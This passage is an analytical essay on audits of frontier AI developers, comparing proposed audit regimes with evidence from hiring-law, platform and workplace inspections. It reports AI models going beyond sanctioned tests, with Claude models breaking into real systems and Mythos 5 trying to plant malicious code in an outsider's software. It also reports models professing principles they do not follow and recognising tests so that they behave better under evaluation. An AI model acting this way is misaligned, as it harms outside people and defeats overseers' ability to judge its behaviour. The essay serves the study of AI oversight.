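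Supporters can reply that many useful checks need no agreed definition of safety. An auditor can establish whether a test took place, whether its result was reported accurately and whether the company kept a promise. Standards may also develop through practice. Desai points to a new service from the American accountancy body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company. The service combines a review of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, and repeats the tests every quarter. The accord's signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, although this would let audited companies help write the rules. The objection is therefore stronger against a certificate that a model is "safe" than against an audit of specific claims.

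There may also be too few qualified auditors. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither group can automatically do the other's job. If all six signatories hire auditors by the end of December, they will compete for the few people who understand both fields. A rush could lead to superficial audits by people who do not know what to look for.

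Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations could work in groups or subcontract specialist tasks, and they propose an accreditation scheme with separate endorsements for different skills. Because there are few frontier developers, a few dozen good auditors could do more here than in an industry with thousands of sites. Illinois also gives the audit market until 2028 to grow. But the extra time helps only if companies and governments use it to train auditors, which neither the Act nor the accord's deadlines require.

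Cost matters most for smaller developers. A $2 million audit, for example, would be 0.4 percent of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.02 percent for one earning $10 billion. Desai, whose firm would receive such fees, accepts that audits could become too expensive for smaller companies and recommends matching the requirements to the risk. Illinois exempts companies below its revenue threshold, which protects most start-ups but also leaves out a small company that trains a dangerous model. Basing the requirement on a model's abilities instead would close that gap, but would impose the cost on companies less able to pay it.

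Developers also have good reason to fear leaks. A stolen model could be worth billions of dollars, and an audit report that describes unfixed weaknesses could help attackers. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled conditions. This comparison is reassuring for documents that auditors can read on site, but less so for access to a model's internals, which could do more damage if stolen. They also accept that the most demanding audits need new technical methods.

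Illinois lets the developer decide what to remove from the published report, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a redaction hides a real trade secret or an embarrassing finding. A company could instead publish less but give the full report to a regulator with suitable security, an option that Brundage and colleagues support in some cases. Illinois, however, allows redactions even in the copy that officials see.

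Another worry is that the rules will protect the companies that helped write them. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, argues that the largest developers can absorb compliance costs that would burden smaller rivals, while presenting themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules. According to Chen, 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass AI safety and transparency rules without shielding the leading companies from competition. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared framework as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

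Large developers may support a rule because they want to avoid fifty different sets of requirements, so their support does not show that the rule is anticompetitive. Illinois's threshold further weakens the cost argument because it applies the audit duty to large companies and exempts their smallest rivals. The objection is stronger against the accord, whose signatories will develop standards together. If those standards later became law, a new competitor might have to follow methods designed around the incumbents' products and staff. Giving independent researchers, smaller developers and public officials a say in the standards would reduce that risk while keeping the audits.

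## What have audits of AI systems shown so far?

Audits of AI systems have so far produced more information than changes in conduct. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software, but few of the employers that researchers checked had done so, and employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. The clearest change in conduct came when Anthropic's staff, while gathering records for METR, found a security incident that their own search had missed. None of these audits had a control group or measured whether fewer people came to harm.

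### New York's hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has covered employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is

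**24 ÷ 30 = 0.8**

American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 must publish it but can keep using the tool, unless another law forbids it.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the audits. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to candidates, less than 5 percent in each case. It is unknown how many of the others broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs.

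Employers have plenty of room to decide that New York City's AI hiring law does not apply to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. A company whose recruiters look at the tool's score alongside a CV can conclude that the law does not apply, and outsiders cannot check how much the score counted. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because a missing audit does not show whether the employer obeyed or broke the law.

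The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that equally, but an employer with a bad result has the strongest reason to decide that its tool is exempt. If all such employers did so, the published audits would look good no matter how biased the other tools were.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can leave out some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if the audit discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) discuss difficulties with the law, including the reliability of the data and the choice of demographic groups.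 They work for an audit company that has built software for complying with the law, so they know the audits well but also have a commercial interest.

### One problem or seventeen?

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

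This was in effect a back-check on the regulator, and it suggests the city missed about 94 percent of the problems. The true figure could be lower, since the 17 were only potential violations. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller blamed the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

An employer that posted nothing faced even less risk of a penalty. The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. Job applicants may also not know that an employer has used a tool, so they may not know to complain. The city could fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or nearly $550,000 over a year for a single violation, but only if it learned of the violation.

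Local Law 144 therefore produced some information about a small and probably unrepresentative group of employers. It may have led a few of them to test tools they would not otherwise have tested, but there is no evidence on whether hiring became fairer. The Comptroller's audit has had a more visible effect, since the department agreed to most of its recommendations, including written procedures, better handling of complaints, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Another check will be needed to show whether the department keeps these promises.

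### Europe's audits of large platforms

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, companies have much less say over whether they must be audited. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the company has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not.

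Most platforms published their first audits in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work. EY audited Meta and Google, and KPMG audited TikTok. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a company that specialises in checking AI systems, audited Wikipedia. The auditors accepted much of what the platforms did but faulted several on particular duties.

These audits produced information and required platforms to answer criticism in writing, but their effect on users is unknown. For example, an auditor can confirm that a platform has assessed the risk its recommendations pose to teenagers without finding out whether fewer teenagers come to harm. Before the system started, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021) warned in *Taming the Few* that auditors who depend on a handful of very large clients might become too close to them. A cutoff study like those of OSHA would be difficult here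 because the Commission has designated only about two dozen companies' services, and few are near the threshold.

### Why METR agreed with Anthropic

Auditors of frontier models have a harder job, because the harm they worry about has not happened. One concern is misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or severe misalignment that its tests had missed. It also argued that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from many of the remaining problems.

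Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the report, which included material omitted from the public one, but relied on no other evidence from Anthropic. They describe the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusion.

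METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Its main reason was that the models' abilities were still limited, and it put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

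METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about how well Anthropic had shown it. Anyone who read only the verdict would miss that disagreement. It matters more as models improve, because the models' limited ability is one reason to think the risk is low, and each new model can weaken that reason.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public report, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

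The review produced information, but there is no sign yet that it changed how Anthropic trains or monitors its models. An earlier review may at least have changed what the company published. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI would automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. It released both its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated.

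### Deeper access, more redactions

METR has since obtained better access. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, a workspace, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, according to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026). Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

Auditors who get more access cannot always publish more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to describe in general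 terms what was missing. It also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers cannot weigh for themselves without seeing it.

Access did allow METR to question one of Anthropic's judgements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Such thresholds are meant to alert a company before the danger arrives, so a dispute over whether a model has crossed one can matter even when both sides think the present risk is low.

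Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science is not yet ready for the outside verification of AI safety that some people want. Companies do not yet make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have not settled on ways to measure that risk. On this view, outside researchers need to see the evidence to debate what it means and develop better measures. That is a good reason to worry about heavy redaction, but private audits can still be useful in the meantime. For example, METR could still tell the public that Anthropic's monitoring looked worse from the inside than from the outside.

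Such reviews can cover several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents that the companies used internally. METR wrote that the companies had not made it leave out anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

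### An incident found while preparing for METR

An audit can change conduct before the auditor reads anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three of the four break-ins by its Claude models. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while preparing material to share with METR. These transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic told the affected organisation and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the company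 found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic might eventually have found the fourth incident without METR, and the wider search relied on one of the company's own models to judge the transcripts. Still, the sequence of events makes it likely that the prospect of outside review led to an earlier discovery. The discovery had a practical effect because an organisation learned that a model had entered its systems.

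The fourth incident also shows that an absence of known problems is much weaker evidence of safety when nobody has searched the logs thoroughly. In March, METR (2026) had agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. By then an early version had already broken into a real system during a test, and nobody had noticed. The break-in was far from a catastrophe and does not refute METR's conclusion.

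### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem in July 2026. It gave models hacking exercises on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into software maintained by a developer unconnected to the test.

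The attack failed, and the institute found no real harm. But testing a powerful AI model can endanger people outside the test, which a restaurant inspection rarely does. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the recent incidents shared a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, thought the experiment was reasonable and disclosing it was right, but agreed that it should have been monitored from the start.

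In response to the incident, the institute stopped turning on internet access by default in these tests. It says it has also improved its security, containment and monitoring (AISI, 2026).

### What models say and what they do

The institute then investigated why the model had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation and added evidence that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or paused to ask it about the developer.

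When asked about an attack and given enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it continued the task without being asked, it attacked anyway. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause harm. An auditor who only questions a model about its principles could therefore get the right answers from a model that does not act on them.

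A second experiment put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The rate was lower for newer Anthropic models, at 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. It rose with newer OpenAI models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic suggests that its training may have contributed to the fall among its models, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. The newer models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than older ones did. Mythos 5 raised it in only 2 percent of runs.

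### Why recognising a test weakens the result

Nursing homes add staff when inspectors arrive, and a model that recognises a test may likewise behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Then

**misbehaviour in tests = misbehaviour when unsuspecting × share of test runs without suspicion**

Two hypothetical models each misbehave in 10 percent of runs when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. The older model suspects a test in 2 percent of test runs, so testers see misbehaviour in 9.8 percent. The newer one suspects a test in 90 percent, so testers see misbehaviour in only 1 percent. The newer model looks almost ten times as safe in testing, but both would misbehave equally often in ordinary use if neither suspected a test there.

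Better training probably explains some of the fall in attacks from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. If the newer model's underlying tendency to attack were still 60 percent, its suspicion that it was being tested would have had to prevent 199 of every 200 attacks, which seems like a lot. But researchers can count only the suspicions that a model writes down. When the institute asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45 percent of the time, far more often than it had mentioned one while working. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

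A model that concludes that its surroundings are simulated may attack because it sees no real victim, so the test could instead make it look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results its tools returned were fabricated. Its 32 percent attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

However, testers cannot simply discount such attacks, because in the original incident Mythos 5 described its target as simulated when the developer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing in it is real.

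A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the institute's tests of four models had found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. That result is useful, but the more easily models can tell they are being tested, the less it shows about how they behave in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges the same limitation in its August report and warns that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

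## How do the AI audit plans compare with inspections that worked?

The audit plans that governments have adopted or negotiated lack most of the features that made inspections work. Under the White House accord, the Illinois law and the EU code, a company chooses its own auditor and can know the audit date in advance. None of the three requires anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work. The most demanding audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would have nearly all the missing features, but nobody can carry them out yet. There are too few frontier developers for a trial that counted accidents to show which plan is best. Researchers can still measure whether auditors report accurately and whether companies do what they promised.

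### The plans beside the evidence

The last word in each table cell is a grade for the inspection evidence on that arrangement. "Good" means a randomised trial supports the arrangement, usually as part of a package, and "fair" means weaker studies do. "Mixed" means the findings conflict, "poor" means studies suggest the arrangement works badly, and "unknown" means there is no relevant study or no known rule to grade.

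| Plan | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Predictability of timing | Access | Checks on the auditor | Publication | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company chooses, no rule reported on fees: poor | By arrangement: poor | No rule reported: unknown | None reported: poor | No rule reported: unknown | Company should fix it, no penalty: mixed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Company chooses and pays: poor | Yearly, by arrangement: poor | Necessary materials, under the company's security rules: fair | Signed report, no back-checks: poor | Summary and redacted report: mixed | Recommendations and a possible fine: fair |
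| EU code | Company appoints: poor | Company knows the dates: poor | Model internals and versions with the fewest safeguards: fair | European Commission can test the model itself: fair | Summaries, where needed: mixed | Fines or loss of market access, under the AI Act: fair |
| AAL-4, from Brundage and colleagues | Independent selection, outside money: good | Continuous checks and unannounced inspections: fair | Whole company: fair | Several independent teams: good | Summary or redacted report: mixed | Left largely to governments: unknown |

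The first column has the strongest evidence. Auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly under a reform that stopped factories from choosing or paying them, and the Chilean vehicle tests suggest that choice matters more than payment. Of the three adopted plans, the EU code does the most to limit an evaluator's dependence on the company. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires independent evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would arguably fail that test, but one with ten clients would still have a reason to please each of them.

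The code also says that 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. This means evaluators don't have to rush, but the company knows for a month that it is being evaluated. The code does bar companies from storing or analysing the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train a later model to pass the same test.

Illinois relies on disclosure to keep auditors honest. According to Latham & Watkins, the audit report must describe the auditor's methods, name the staff involved and explain how the auditor handled conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must also sign it, so officials know whom to question. Illinois does not require anyone to repeat the tests.

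The European Commission could repeat some features of the inspections that worked. Since August it has had the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its capacity is limited, as the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

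The evidence on publishing inspection results is mixed. OSHA's press releases led nearby employers to improve, but restaurant grades have not clearly reduced illness. An Illinois audit report may have less effect than an OSHA press release because OSHA wrote its own releases and described the violations, while in Illinois the company publishes the summary and decides what to redact. The Act also exempts some information from the state's freedom of information law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so journalists may not be able to obtain what the company leaves out.

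The accord has no penalties, although Mascellino reports that its text allows for the measures to become law eventually. Some of the evidence on audits without penalties is encouraging, since deaths fell in the American jails that sought accreditation. The accord could similarly help a developer that wants to find its own faults, but it probably won't help one that mainly wants to announce that it has an auditor.

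AAL-4 has the best grades and is the furthest from being usable. It would need hardware that proves what the company's computers have been doing, and rewards for whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues guessed in January 2026 that it might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Their plan requires auditors to be paid by someone other than the company only at the two highest levels. But assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund are the features with the best evidence, and a government could do both now for the simplest audits because neither needs new technology.

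### Where the evidence transfers

The evidence on auditors' incentives should apply well to AI, because auditors want to be rehired whether their clients make textiles or AI models. The pressure to please clients could be even greater in AI, where there are fewer of them. An auditor that lost one factory in Gujarat had thousands of other possible clients, while an AI auditor with two clients would lose half its business if one left.

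The best counterexample is METR's reviews, which have publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate even though METR depends on developers' consent for access. But Anthropic chose to invite that scrutiny. A developer that hires an auditor only because Illinois requires one may look for somebody less critical.

Surprise audits should be more useful for checking a company's daily practices, which it can change quickly, than for checking how it built its systems. If managers knew an audit was coming, they could postpone a risky internal experiment until the auditors had left, or put more staff on reviewing safety alerts during the audit, much as nursing homes add nurses for an inspection. They would find it harder to rebuild their computer security or retrain a model in time.

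The deterrence condition from the start also applies, but the weak point is different. Federal OSHA rarely reaches the average workplace, whereas Illinois's auditors will visit every large developer each year. What remains uncertain is whether they will notice a problem and how much it will then cost the company. Suppose an auditor has a 50 percent chance of noticing that a company skipped a safety test, and the state always wins the maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. The expected penalty is

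**1 × 0.5 × $1 million = $500,000**

A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour. If the test would delay an important release by a week, the fine is unlikely to change the decision. Under the same assumptions, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of revenue gives an expected penalty of $150 million. That is more than five days' revenue, which managers would find harder to ignore.

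Illinois may therefore have to rely more on pressure from customers, investors and employees than on fines. Johnson's work on press releases suggests that employers fear their own workers' reaction, and AI developers compete fiercely for researchers. No one knows whether those researchers would leave over a bad audit.

### Where the comparison weakens

A workplace inspector can check a machine against a written rule, but AI auditors have no settled standard for how safe a model must be. In an undated discussion of outside evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute judged the science too immature to use evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

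The Gujarat evidence is most relevant to factual claims, because a second auditor can check them. It is less relevant to judgments about whether a risk is acceptable, since two honest auditors may disagree about that.

AI products also change faster than most inspected sites. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", such as a developer loosening a filter the day after the auditors leave. They also warn that auditors may examine a safer public model while staff use a riskier one internally.

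In Illinois, large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every quarter. But companies write these summaries themselves, and an auditor may not look at the evidence behind them until months later.

Because there are so few companies, auditors can examine all of them and don't need to guess which are the most dangerous. But the small number also makes the results of earlier studies less useful for prediction. A 9 percent average reduction across thousands of workplaces may combine large improvements at some with none at others. An inspectorate that visits thousands of sites can rely on the average, but with six companies the result may depend on how one or two of them respond.

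The largest difference is in the type of harm. Most of the inspection studies measured common events such as injuries, infections and falls. An audit could reduce an AI company's minor incidents without addressing the causes of a disaster, especially if the disaster involved an ability that no earlier model had.

Even so, a small effect on a very large harm can be worth paying for. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, the amount at which Illinois considers property damage catastrophic. If an audit reduced that chance by 9 percent, it would prevent an average of

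**0.01 × 0.09 × $1 billion = $900,000**

of damage a year. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-2 audit, their second level, would cost $1 million or more. The audit would nearly pay for itself, and if the possible damage were $10 billion it would be a bargain. Both the 1 percent and the 9 percent are invented for AI, though, and no trial could confirm the second figure.

### How long would a trial take?

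Imagine that researchers assign some developers to audits and others to none, and then count serious incidents. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The number of years of data needed in each group is then roughly

**firm-years per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)²**

where *a* is the number of incidents per company per year without audits and *b* is the number with them. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists. With one incident per company per year and a 9 percent reduction, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.91, so the trial needs

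**7.84 × 1.91 ÷ 0.0081 ≈ 1,850 firm-years per group**

If the accord's six signatories formed two groups of three, that would take more than 600 years. The table shows how the requirement changes with the frequency of incidents and the size of the effect.

| Incidents per company per year | Firm-years per group to detect a 9% fall | Firm-years per group to detect a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | Less than 1 |
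| 1 | 1,850 | 47 |
| 1 in 100 years | 185,000 | 4,700 |

If minor incidents are counted, as in the first row, three companies could supply the required 19 firm-years in a little over six years. But the formula assumes that all companies have the same underlying incident rate, and one may have ten times as many incidents as another for reasons unrelated to audits.

Randomisation cannot solve this problem with so few companies. There are only 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. Even if the three audited companies had the three lowest incident rates, a random draw would produce a split that extreme, in either direction, 10 percent of the time. A test based on the draw could therefore never reach the 5 percent threshold, however many incidents the researchers counted.

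Audits can also increase the number of known incidents. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while preparing records for METR, so a simple count would have made outside scrutiny look harmful. Incident counts are still worth publishing, but they cannot be the main test of whether audits work.

Auditor accuracy is much easier to study. Suppose 29 percent of findings are false when companies choose their auditors and 5 percent are false when someone else does, about the same change as in Gujarat. By the equivalent formula for percentages, researchers would need to re-check only about 35 findings in each group. The real number would be higher, because an auditor who gets one finding wrong is more likely to get others wrong, but a single round of audits could still produce enough findings.

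The other useful measure is what companies do between the audit and any accident. Researchers could record how often a company runs its promised pre-release tests, how quickly it fixes reported weaknesses, and what share of its models' activity it monitors. They could also test whether the monitoring works by planting harmless examples of bad behaviour and counting how many of them staff notice.

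None of these measures proves that a catastrophe has become less likely, and companies may learn to do well on whatever auditors count. Apollo Research, itself an AI auditor, listed "overfitting to audits" and false confidence among the dangers of auditing in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023). As with restaurant grades, the best protection is a second measure that the company does not know about in advance.

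### What can nuclear power and aviation add?

Nuclear power and aviation seem closer to frontier AI than restaurants do. Both have relatively few operators, complicated technology and rare disasters, and both have strict outside oversight. But there is little causal evidence on whether that oversight prevents accidents, partly because the oversight is so thorough.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at every operating nuclear plant, which leaves researchers no uninspected plants for comparison. Airlines likewise cannot carry passengers without a regulator's approval. Flying has become much safer over the decades, but aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control also improved, so the trend does not show how much inspectors contributed.

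The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, runs a safety audit and generally reports fewer accidents among airlines that have passed it. But well-run airlines may be more likely to seek and pass the audit, so this comparison has the same problem as the studies of safety certificates.

A randomised trial of nuclear inspections would be even less practical than one of AI audits. Suppose a country has 94 reactors, about as many as the United States, and each has a serious accident once every 1,000 years on average. To detect that an inspection programme halved the risk, researchers would need about 47,000 reactor-years of data in each group, which would take 1,000 years with 47 reactors per group.

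Nuclear power and aviation are more useful as a guide to which events to count. Unplanned reactor shutdowns and near-collisions between aircraft are far more common than disasters, and investigators can study what led to them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* similarly defines a near miss for AI as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not.

The number of near misses recorded depends on people reporting them, so a company where staff feel safe to admit mistakes may report more than a more dangerous one. Near misses may also have different causes from the worst accidents. An auditor can deal with uneven reporting by independently searching a sample of records, but this doesn't address any difference in causes.

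### Designs that researchers could test

Six companies are too few to randomise between, but each audit will contain dozens or hundreds of separate findings. Researchers can randomise within each company, for example by assigning different findings, subjects or weeks to different kinds of check. They would then compare each company with itself, so lasting differences between companies would matter much less.

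Regulators could start by testing a system that assigns auditors and pays them from a pool of fees. They could divide each audit into subjects, such as biological risks, computer security and internal controls. The company would choose the auditor for a random half of the subjects. For the rest, a public body would draw an auditor from an approved list and pay them from the pool. A separate team would then re-check findings from both halves without knowing who had chosen the auditor.

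Auditing six companies would cost about $6 million a year, plus administration, based on Brundage and colleagues' lower estimate for an AAL-2 audit. A levy could raise the money. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the state's cost of running the law, so extending that charge to cover auditors' fees would not be a radical step.

The best objection to assigning auditors at random is that few are qualified. A random draw might replace an expert the company knows with someone less capable, or with a firm that has worked for a rival. Drawing only from specialists in the subject and letting companies object to genuine conflicts of interest would help. But if only two or three firms can do the work, they will audit the same companies repeatedly, and random assignment alone will not make them independent.

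Back-checks need fewer people. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's factual findings, without telling the auditor in advance which ones. If an audit contained 200 findings and 10 were false, re-checking 40 would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one false finding. To test whether back-checks improve accuracy, researchers could lead different groups of auditors to expect different shares of their findings to be repeated, then re-check the same number of findings from each group.

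If re-checking a finding costs as much as the original work, re-checking a fifth of a $1 million audit would cost about $200,000. Re-checking is probably the best value of the designs here, because it deters careless work and measures accuracy.

However, a different result does not prove that the auditor was wrong. The company may have changed its filters between the two tests, and the same model can answer the same question differently twice. To rule out these explanations, the company would have to keep a copy of the audited model with its settings and logs, and the second team would need to repeat each test many times. Keeping more copies of a powerful model also increases the risk that one is stolen.

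Unscheduled access would make it harder for companies to prepare. An auditor could draw several dates a year at random and ask to see the models in use on each date, including internal ones. Unlike restaurant inspectors, AI auditors can also choose a week that has already passed and read its logs, when it is too late for the company to prepare. This works only if the company keeps complete logs and cannot alter them unnoticed. Researchers could compare the problems auditors find in these weeks with those they find in weeks the company knew about beforehand.

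Reading old logs also helps when models can recognise tests, because logs of ordinary work show what a model did when it had less reason to suspect one. A surprise visit catches staff unprepared, but it doesn't stop a model from noticing that an evaluator is questioning it.

Continuous access could cost several million dollars a year per company, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their top two levels. Checking only a few weeks drawn from each year would presumably cost much less. Security is the strongest objection, since an outsider with standing access to unreleased models is an attractive target for spies, and the logs may contain users' private conversations. Auditors could use software that lets them run a test without copying the model. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried such software, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

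Staggered starts, as in the Seattle restaurant trial, would give researchers a comparison group without permanently exempting anyone. Seattle staggered its ratings by region, but for AI audits the better unit is one subject at one company. Six companies and four subjects give 24 combinations, and deeper audits of these could begin in random order over two years. A separate team would measure whether the company's promised controls were working before and after each audit began.

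Staggering the deeper audits would not raise their annual cost, but the repeated measurements would cost extra. If the audits work, staggering them will also leave some risks without their protection for up to two years, so the most dangerous subjects should not be part of the draw. Illinois requires its basic audit of every existing large developer from the same date, so only checks beyond that minimum could be staggered. The accord would allow more staggering, because its signatories have not set a date for finishing any audit.

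Spillovers are the main threat to this design. A company that knows its biosecurity audit will begin next year may improve its controls now, and better logging for one subject may help with all the others. Both would make the audits look less effective than they are. Researchers could keep the order secret until shortly before each audit begins, but the companies would still know that every subject would eventually be audited.
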